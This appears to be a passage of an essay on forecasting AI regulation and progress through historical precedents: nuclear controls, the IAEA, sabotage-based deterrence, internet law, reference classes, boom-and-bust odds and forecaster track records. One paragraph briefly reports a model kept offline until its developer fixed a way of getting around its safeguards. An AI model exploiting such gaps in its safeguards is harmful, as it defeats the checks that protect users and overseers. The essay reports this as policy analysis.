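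Defenders of chip controls can reply that by the time the controls weaken, the leading companies will have moved on to more capable systems, and that the controls decide who reaches each capability first. Uranium controls weakened too, as centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to conceal than it was in the 1940s, and a Pakistani network was selling the designs until 2003. But that took decades, and a delay of two or three years is valuable only if governments have a plan for using it.

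### An agency like the IAEA

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, and many of the works in Hatz's review discuss it as a model. Most also list its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software changes faster than an institution can respond, and AI companies are not states. Many of the works favor combining parts of several existing bodies instead.

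Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology never had a clear line between peaceful and military use, though critics often cite one as a difference from AI. Most crises over the spread of the bomb were disputes about where that line lay, and governments drew it through long negotiation. The lack of a line in AI therefore suggests that drawing one will be slow, but not impossible.

A more serious difficulty is what an AI agency could offer countries in return for inspections. When President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, he promised to share civilian nuclear technology that most countries lacked, and they accepted inspections partly for that reason. An AI agency needs something equally attractive. It could offer access to the best models or to chips, but a country that can download a nearly equivalent model for free has little reason to let inspectors in. The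 proposal therefore depends on how much better the best models are than the freely available ones, as well as on whether inspectors have anything to count.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The third proposal involves no agency. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. The paper adapts mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to launch nuclear missiles because the other could still strike back. In the paper's version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country that seemed close to dominating the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centers. The threat of sabotage would keep countries from trying.

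The threat to attack a rival's AI project works only if countries can see a dangerous project in time, damage it badly enough, and be sure which project to attack. Each of these is in doubt. If AI can improve its own software on a fixed number of chips, a data center would look much the same during a takeoff as it had a month earlier. A company can also spread its work over several sites. A deeper difference, which Zaidi and Dafoe point out, is that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, while AI has no obvious level at which more of it stops being useful. Without such a level, competition over AI lacks much of what made the nuclear standoff stable.

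Hendrycks and his coauthors reply that large data centers are hard to hide, that spies can learn a great deal from a company's staff, and that governments can agree in advance on which actions would provoke which response. These are reasonable points about whether sabotage is possible, but whether it deters anyone is a separate question. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, meant to stop a nuclear weapons program, is a closer precedent for that question than the Cold War. Some historians think the attack made things worse, because Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret program.

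### Who pays if it stops

The economic historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to nuclear comparisons in general. His essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), notes that the White House has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. He thinks familiar analogies console people because everyone knows that fascism lost and that the superpowers managed the arms race. He also cites his colleague Esteban Actis, who observes that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash and concludes that nobody now has any incentive to slow AI down.

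AI investment is projected to take a much larger share of the US economy than the Manhattan Project did. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1 percent of US output from 1942 to 1945. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze 2026) quotes a projection of $10.3 trillion for data centers and related AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of output a year and about 15 times the Manhattan Project's share. If all of this spending stopped at once, the direct loss would be close to the fall in US output in the recession of 2007 to 2009, although part of the money goes to imported chips and would not be lost at home. New Left Review's *After AI* puts the value of the big American companies tied to AI at well over half of the US economy. That comparison sounds more alarming than it should, because it sets the price of companies against one year's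 production.

This difference has reversed within a few years. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina (about 2019), listed the size of the investment as one of the five, because no AI project came close to what the bomb had cost. That was true at the time, but differences between AI and a precedent can change, so a list of them needs a date.

Actis's conclusion is weaker than the observation. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders and was also hard to stop. The scientists began it because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered. According to an engineering history by Brian Potter, summarized in the newsletter The Diff, officials wanted to end the war with Japan sooner and did not want to have wasted so much money. Also, most proposed AI rules would not stop development. A company that has to test a model before selling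 it can keep building data centers.

An economy's dependence on a boom can also end when the boom does. Fortune (2026) compares AI with the American railroads of the 1870s, another enormous private construction project, which was hit by the financial crash of 1873. Several midwestern states regulated railroad rates in those years, and Congress followed in 1887. So governments have regulated an industry that much of the economy depended on, though slowly.

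Nuclear history has frightened many forecasters rather than consoled them. The experts in Yusuf's survey kept expecting the worst. Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts shared a picture of the past in which the bomb always spreads, which narrowed the policies they could imagine. Historians are also revising the comforting version of this history. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, describes a new book by Benjamin Wilson in which Cold War scientists gained money and influence by advising the government and advocating arms control while weapons development continued. A comforting analogy can also be accurate. Tooze's most persuasive point is narrower and concerns the sixth question in the search procedure. The government that owned the bomb lost little by pausing, whereas investors in the companies that own AI would lose a great deal.

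### Why Washington left the internet alone

People who expect light regulation of AI usually cite two American decisions. The first is Section 230, passed in 1996. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for what a user posted, because Prodigy removed some messages and so acted like a publisher. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress reversed the ruling by providing that a service is not the publisher of what its users write, even if it removes some posts. The second is the Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* of July 1997, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead.

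Part of the internet's light regulation came from judges applying the constitutional protection of speech, though the usual account credits politicians' restraint. The 1996 law that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to show minors "indecent" material online, because Congress was alarmed about pornography. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in June 1997, less than a week before the *Framework* came out. A forecaster who thinks only about what politicians wanted will miss the courts' role.

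Other conditions also helped. Fewer than one in five American households was online in 1997. Starting a website cost little, so regulators would have faced thousands of small firms and few obvious culprits. The internet ran over telephone lines that were already heavily regulated, so phone companies could not refuse to carry it.

AI differs in nearly all these respects. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that computing technologies tend to spread widely among users while production stays concentrated, and that both patterns are stronger with AI. A handful of companies train the most capable models, at a cost few others could meet, so regulators can easily identify them. Section 230 protects a service from liability for what other people write, but a chatbot writes its own answers, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover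 those answers.

The public also became worried much earlier. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. In an interview on the CFR website, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, keep innovation alive and calm an anxious public all at once, and he thinks these goals conflict.

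Freedom of speech is the cause most likely to reappear with AI. AI companies can argue that their models' output is protected speech, and courts have only begun to consider this argument. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept it at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI. If higher courts accept it, the internet will become a much stronger precedent for AI, whatever Congress wants.

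### The record to December 2026

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows neither precedent. Hatz observes that it borrows from product safety law, imposing stricter duties on riskier uses. Its strictness is still in dispute, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses.

The internet precedent was influential in Washington for a time but much less so in the states. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* on June 2 that neither the race between companies nor the race between superpowers was "in any meaningful sense regulated," and that Washington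 had resisted state regulation and left the matter to Congress.

Within weeks the federal government was keeping an AI model offline, which it never did to a website in the 1990s. The newsletter *AI #173* reported that Anthropic's Fable model had been offline for a week, and that the Trump administration would let it return once the company fixed a way of getting around its safeguards. The newsletter argued that this condition was impossible to meet, because a model that can write secure code can also find the holes in insecure code. Fable did come back. The episode shows why the difference in the number of developers matters, since officials can act without a new law when they have only one company to deal with.

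Congress was still considering bills in the fall. In October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had circulated a draft under which the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill. Like Section 230, the draft would also override some state laws.

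China's actions look more like the nuclear precedent, up to a point. On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so both countries now treat parts of AI as strategic goods. But the Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and it does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. The nuclear precedent has no equivalent to the open-source exemption, since no government ever made its bomb designs public while controlling the rest of its nuclear technology.

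A September summit between the two governments also produced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides and five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen, and Trump said they agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed. The US Treasury secretary said they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

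Statements of this kind were common in 1946 too. That October, while his own bomb program was running at full speed, Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary." Neither country has offered to let the other count its chips, which would be better evidence of a common interest.

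## How to turn an imperfect precedent into a probability

AI resembles both nuclear weapons and the internet in some ways, but the two comparisons lead to opposite forecasts about AI regulation. To give a probability, a forecaster needs a way to choose which past cases to count, and then a way to adjust for the differences she finds between those cases and AI.

### Reference class tennis

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes three people forecasting what would happen if AI began to improve itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong put the idea in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson put it in the class of jumps in economic growth and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers,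 after which nothing went on as before. Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterward that AI belonged in their class all along. Yudkowsky calls this reference class tennis.

He contrasts it with a forecast about homework. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked about earlier essays, the students said they had finished those one day early too. A forecaster can answer "one day" without further analysis because the next essay will be much like the earlier ones, whereas the eras in Hanson's class aren't even much like one another.

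Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant one projection to end the argument. He thought people should debate how reliable each side's concepts are and how well they have worked before, and that this applies to Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving" as much as to growth rates. That seems fair, because a forecaster who refuses to pick a reference class still relies on ideas she took from past cases. The post *Multitudinous outside views* raises a related worry, that if the choice of class is subjective, a forecast from base rates rests on personal judgment. It does, but she can choose the class before she knows what forecast it will give.

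### List the cases first

Suppose a list has twelve technologies, six of which spread within ten years. The base rate is 50 percent. A forecaster who is free to pick any four of them can report a rate as low as 0 percent or as high as 100 percent without saying anything false.

To avoid choosing cases by their outcomes, a forecaster can write down a rule for which cases to include before looking up what happened. The rule might be "every technology since 1850 that American households had to buy or subscribe to." It must not mention the outcome, because adding "and that most households eventually used" would remove the failures and make it look as if household technologies always succeed. Since the forecaster already knows how electricity and the internet turned out, she can ask somebody else to apply the rule. Then she looks up the outcome of every case and publishes the whole list, including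 the cases she dropped and why. A critic who thinks a case is missing can add it and see how much the success rate changes.

In the same comments, Yudkowsky suggests replacing the labels on cases with descriptions of what happened. "Electricity took forty years" becomes "factory owners with working steam engines mostly kept them until they put up new buildings." This makes it easier to see that the case is somewhat relevant to a hospital with a working record system and barely relevant to a free app.

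Two lists made this way may still give different rates, and the forecaster should then report both. If the rates are close, she can stop arguing about the reference class.

### Structured analogies

People who forecast by analogy usually reason from a single case. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a procedure in which each expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates how similar each is to the new case, and notes which possible outcome of the new case matches each analogy's outcome. An administrator then derives the forecast, for example by taking the outcome that matches the highest-rated analogy, so that experts can't change a result they dislike.

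They tested the procedure on eight conflicts in which people had to predict what the parties would decide.

| Forecasters | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts using their own judgment | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Of these, experts who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Letting experts work together did not help. In an earlier version of the paper, *Structured analogies in forecasting*, Green (2004) describes the 32 percent as only slightly better than chance.

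In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), the doctoral thesis behind this work, experts working alone with structured analogies made 60 forecasts and got 27 right, or 45 percent. At the unaided rate of about one in three, they would have got 20 right. The evidence for the method is therefore about seven extra correct forecasts across only eight conflicts, and a different eight could easily have given a larger gap or none. The 60 percent figure comes from a subset of those forecasts, and people with direct experience of a similar conflict may be better forecasters with or without the procedure.

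Green also asked 21 game theorists, who did no better than the unaided experts. The best method was role-play, which used no precedents. Groups made up largely of students acted out the conflicts, and their decisions matched the real ones 62 percent of the time. Experts had expected other experts to beat students whatever the method. A role-play may therefore be more useful than a list of treaties for forecasting how two governments will negotiate over AI.

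These tests provide little evidence about forecasting technology. A conflict ends in one of a few decisions by known parties, whereas a technology can spread at many speeds and to many extents. The experts in them could also draw on conflicts they had lived through. Someone who has installed record systems in several hospitals has similar experience to draw on when forecasting hospital AI, but nobody has such experience of AI takeoff.

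The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, provides larger but less specific evidence. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomized trial in which volunteers who took an hour of training made better forecasts than those who didn't. The training covered the outside view along with probability and common biases, so the trial can't show how much the outside view contributed.

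### Davidson's estimate of AI timelines

The most careful attempt to apply reference classes to the arrival of AGI is now more than five years old. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked what a person should believe who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person would learn only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. (Davidson later co-wrote the takeoff model with the median r of 1.2.)

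He started from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next try. By 2020 AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so its chance in the next year was 1/66, and its chance by the end of 2036 was about 20 percent. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the very first year of research, which is absurd. Davidson replaced the 2 with a number chosen from history. In the simplest version,

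chance of AGI within k years = k / (X + n + k − 1)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- X sets the starting point. Before any research, the chance of success in the first year is 1/X, and there is about a 50 percent chance of success within the first X years.
- n is the number of years that have already passed without success.
- k is the number of years ahead, which is 16 for a forecast from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036.

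As Epoch AI explains, the model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. Davidson compared four reference classes to choose X.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first-year chance, 1/X | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one | Most |
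| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson had the best data on the conjectures, but he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. He settled on an X of about 300, which gives a 16/379, or 4.2 percent, chance of AGI by 2036. An X of 100 gives 8.9 percent, and an X of 1,000 gives 1.5 percent.

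Davidson then counted trials by effort instead of years. If each 1 percent rise in total research work is a trial, the estimate rises to 8 percent, because the number of AI researchers was growing faster than is usual in research. If each 1 percent rise in the computing power behind the largest AI system is a trial, the estimate rises to 15 percent. He gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30 percent, kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent by 2036.

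Some of this is now out of date. For the version based on computing power, Davidson's conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. In 2023 Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than that. The rate of 1/170 a year for mathematical conjectures is also dated, because it came from human mathematicians and AI is now settling famous open problems.

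The larger problem is that the formula doesn't account for partial progress. At the end of 2026, n is 70 and k is 10, so with an X of 300 the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6 percent. Most of the fall from 4.2 percent happens because 2036 is closer. But the chance for a single year has also fallen, from 1/364 to 1/370, because the last six years count only as six more failures, even though AI went from writing passable paragraphs to doing research in that time. Erdil, the skeptic in Patel's November debate, gave a 20 percent chance to something more extreme than AGI by 2029.

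Davidson called the estimate a starting point that other evidence should move, and said that choosing the classes and relating them to AGI was highly subjective. He published the classes, the weights and a tool that lets readers enter their own numbers. Readers can still argue over which reference classes to use, but they can find exactly which input they dispute. It would be a mistake to quote the 8 percent today as what history implies about AI.

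### Adjusting the odds: the data center boom

AI companies and their suppliers are spending enormous sums on data centers, and investors want to know whether the boom will end in a bust. The historical record is much better for this narrower question.

Commentators often rely on a short list of precedents. *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026) compares AI with canals, railroads, electrification, the financial crisis and fiber-optic cable, and observes that such episodes usually caused massive losses. They did, but a list like this is unlikely to include a quiet boom that paid its investors back.

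Among nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, William Gildea found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out, and three in four of them ended in a bust (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. These booms include British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

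They see one large difference. Companies in past busts built ahead of paying customers, and so far AI companies have not. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. The difference has a mechanism and a direction, so it passes at least the first two of the five tests, but the forecaster doesn't know its size.

Odds make the calculation easy. Three busts for every boom that ended well is odds of 3 to 1. To allow for a trait of the new case, she multiplies:

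new odds = old odds × (share of busts with the trait ÷ share of other booms with the trait)

| How common the trait was in busts, compared with other booms | Odds of a bust | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Half as common | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| A quarter as common | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |

If the trait is equally common in both groups, it doesn't change the probability of a bust, however reassuring it sounds. If it is a quarter as common in busts as in the other group, the probability of a bust falls to just under 50%.

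Gildea's data could supply the factor. The class has roughly 150 busts and 50 other booms. Suppose (these counts are invented) that revenue was covering costs in 30 of the busts and 20 of the other booms. Those are 20 percent and 40 percent of their groups, so the factor is one half. Halving the class's 3-to-1 odds of a bust gives 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent, which matches the direct count of 30 busts among the 50 booms with the trait. If only 15 of the busts had the trait, the factor would be a quarter.

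Each boom has to be counted at the same stage. Taken literally, Warren and Gildea's statement about past busts would make the factor zero and a bust impossible, which they don't conclude. A company can easily cover its costs in the third year of a boom and fail to cover them in the fifth, after the capacity it ordered in the third year arrives. So the right comparison is with past booms while prices were still rising, not with what investigators found after the bust.

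Recent figures on AI would show whether the trait is likely to last:

- **Revenue growth.** To cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue has to grow by 64 percent a year, according to Warren and Gildea. That means reaching about 2.7 times its present level by the end of the second year.
- **Who is paying.** *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Nvidia investing in OpenAI, which fills its data centers with Nvidia's chips. If much of the revenue is investors' money going around in this way, it says little about customers. A forecaster would want the share that comes from businesses and people who use AI and pay for it out of their own income.
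- **Borrowing.** Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that capital spending at five big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) more than quadrupled in five years, from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts put it above $800 billion for 2026, which for the first time is more than the cash their operations bring in. The companies are turning to leases, joint ventures and private loans, which make it harder to see who owes what.

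The borrowing, however, is evidence for a bust. Warren and Gildea name two traits that AI shares with past busts: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. Suppose those traits together were twice as common in booms that went bust as in other booms. Then even with a factor of a quarter for revenue, the odds of a bust would be 3 × 2 × ¼, or 1.5 to 1, which puts the probability back at 60 percent.

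Multiplying like this assumes that the traits are unrelated within each group. They probably aren't, since companies that build ahead of demand have to borrow. Counting the booms that had the whole combination would be safer, but there may be only a handful among 200. Kedrosky, for example, thinks government, technology, real estate and credit are all driving the AI boom at once, and that perhaps only the railroads compare, but one case isn't enough to estimate a factor.

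The choice of reference class matters much less than the factor. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) tested 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 for a rapid rise and fall in the share prices of the companies behind them. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, 37 of them, or 73 percent, produced bubbles, which is odds of 2.6 to 1. With a factor of one half, this class gives a probability of 57 percent, compared with 60 percent for Gildea's. The two studies define their events differently and probably share many cases, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But a day of work on this forecast would be better used studying the revenue of past booms than choosing between the classes.

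None of these numbers is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Railroads and fiber-optic cable ruined many investors but remained useful.

### Mixing two models

The odds method requires counting past cases with and without the trait. Often this is impossible because no past case has the trait, as would be true if AI did the work of fitting itself into firms.

In that situation the forecaster can ask how likely it is that the old mechanism still operates, and combine the precedent with a second model for the case in which it doesn't:

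P = w × P(old) + (1 − w) × P(new)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- P is the forecast.
- w is the chance that the mechanism behind the precedent still holds.
- P(old) is the probability that the precedent gives.
- P(new) is the probability from a model that does without the old mechanism.

In an invented example, a forecaster asks whether most large insurers will let AI settle routine claims without a person within five years. Only one in ten earlier office systems spread that fast, because staff had to rewrite every procedure by hand. A second model assumes that AI does most of the rewriting and that regulators and customers set the pace, and it gives a probability of 50 percent.

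| Chance that the old mechanism holds | From the precedent | From the second model | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 10% = 9% | 0.1 × 50% = 5% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 10% = 6% | 0.4 × 50% = 20% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 10% = 3% | 0.7 × 50% = 35% | 38% |

Even a forecaster who is 90 percent sure that the precedent still applies ends up with a probability almost 1.5 times the precedent's own. This is typical when base rates are low, because a small chance that the old process no longer operates can add more to the total than the process itself.

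People tend to argue about w and neglect the second model. A 50 percent that only means "who knows" raises the forecast as much as a 50 percent that somebody has worked out. If w is 0.6 and the second model could reasonably give anything from 20 to 80 percent, the forecast runs from 14 to 38 percent, the range in the table. Before working hard on w, the forecaster should also check the gap between the models. Here it is 40 points, so changing w by 0.1 moves the forecast by 4 points. If the second model gave 15 percent, the same change would move the forecast by only half a point, and she could leave w as it is.

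She can estimate w by listing the parts of the old mechanism and checking which remain. For the insurers, she might find out how much of the rewriting AI did at a few that have started. If staff still did nearly all of it, w should be high, whatever the software company promises. Few people have a long enough record of scored forecasts about AI to know whether they set such weights too high or too low, so it is sensible to show the result for several values of w.

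The mix also covers only the cases where the mechanism is fully intact or completely gone. If AI does half of the rewriting, neither model describes the insurers, and she would need a third model or a precedent in which outside contractors did part of the work.

Two mistakes are easy to make with this method. One is to count the same difference twice, by raising the precedent's 10 percent because AI can rewrite procedures and then lowering w for the same reason. The other is to average the two models' timelines as if they were probabilities. A probability of 26 percent is the right number for a bet on the insurers. But if one model predicts that adoption will take 30 years and the other predicts 5, the weighted average of 20 years is a timeline that neither model predicts. An insurer planning its hiring would do better to keep both estimates and find out early which one is closer.

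## How to notice that a precedent has stopped holding

An insurer that keeps two estimates needs to know when new results justify dropping one. Every forecast misses by some amount, so a forecaster who abandons a precedent at the first miss will abandon many good ones. She has to distinguish ordinary misses from those caused by a change in the process that produced the historical record.

### Structural breaks

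Economists call a lasting change of that kind a structural break. In books such as *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry traced most large, persistent errors in economic forecasts to a shift in the average around which a series moves. Other changes in the process usually affect forecasts much less.

A bakery shows why. It sells an average of 200 loaves a day, and half of any good or bad day's difference from the average carries over to the next day. The baker forecasts with

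tomorrow's sales = m + φ × (today's sales − m)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- m is average daily sales, 200 loaves.
- φ (phi) is the share of today's difference from the average that carries over to tomorrow, here 0.5.

Then a school opens next door and the true average rises to 300. The baker goes on using 200.

| Day after the opening | Actual sales | Baker's forecast | Forecast of "same as yesterday" |
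|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 275 | 225 | 250 |
| 3 | 288 | 238 | 275 |
| 4 | 294 | 244 | 288 |

She is 50 loaves short every day. Her error is (1 − φ) × (new average − old average), and it does not shrink with time because the formula keeps pulling the forecast toward the old average. If the average had instead stayed at 200 and φ had dropped to 0.2, she would forecast too many loaves after a good day and too few after a bad one. Over a month these errors would roughly cancel, and she might never notice the change.

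Predicting that today will be the same as yesterday is less accurate in normal times, but it recovers from the shift within days. Clements and Hendry found that in economic data, too, simple rules that start from the latest figure often beat a carefully built model after a structural break.

A run of errors in the same direction is therefore the sign to watch for. It is easy to dismiss because each error has its own excuse. A baker who trusts last year's average sales can blame a school fair on Monday and a supermarket's bread shortage on Tuesday, and go on like this for weeks. If she had written down beforehand that she would stop using the average after selling out ten days in a row, she would have made that decision before she had any particular miss to explain away.

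### How forecasts about AI have scored

Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for professional forecasters on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to get 12.7 percent right by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model got 50 percent. The forecasts in a second contest, for 2023, were also too low.

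The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

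| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the clearest miss because AI either reached the gold standard or did not, whereas the probability assigned to a test score also depends on how finely the question divides the possible scores. The mistakes in the four rows are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would get all of them wrong.

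The superforecasters' error about AI looks more like a misjudged trend in one field than general caution about technology, because both they and the experts were too optimistic on the tournament's climate questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. For direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tons a year, while the actual amount was about 0.01 million.

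Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. That was partly luck in the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. But predicting no change would have done terribly on the AI tests.

People who use recent data to forecast a short time ahead have done better. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted results for the end of 2025.

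| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% with OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

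Even this extremely optimistic group underestimated revenue by nearly half. Many seem to have assumed that it would grow two- or threefold a year, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Forecasting one year ahead is also much easier than forecasting three, so the survey doesn't show that its respondents were better forecasters than the tournament's participants.

The newest figures suggest that many forecasters are still catching up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from an actual figure of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

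The same panel changed its view of AI's effect on society much less. It rated the effect on a ten-level scale, where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. In nine months, the experts' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If AI that outperforms top professionals in all non-physical work arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

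Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

The economist Robin Hanson, who found the three modes of growth, used the precedent of earlier AI booms, which had collapsed, in a 2016 post called *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*. He thought that most firms asking for advanced AI really needed simple statistics applied to cleaner data, which was fair about many firms in 2016. But the boom has lasted another ten years, and its products earn tens of billions of dollars, which those of earlier AI booms never did. A bust in share prices may still come, as it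 did after most of the booms that Gildea counted, but the post's title gives no date for one. Without a date, Hanson's forecast can't be wrong yet, and someone who relied on it in 2016 would have had no point at which to stop relying on it.

### Breaks that people expected too soon

A precedent can hold for years after an expert declares it over. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now," because software would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed, and *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks the prediction as missed. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent by 2025, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the paper that he had been talking only about reading images, and that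 he was wrong about timing but not direction.

Hinton's claim about software was much closer to the truth than his advice about training. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result. When reading a scan gets faster, doctors can order more scans, so the need for radiologists doesn't fall in proportion.

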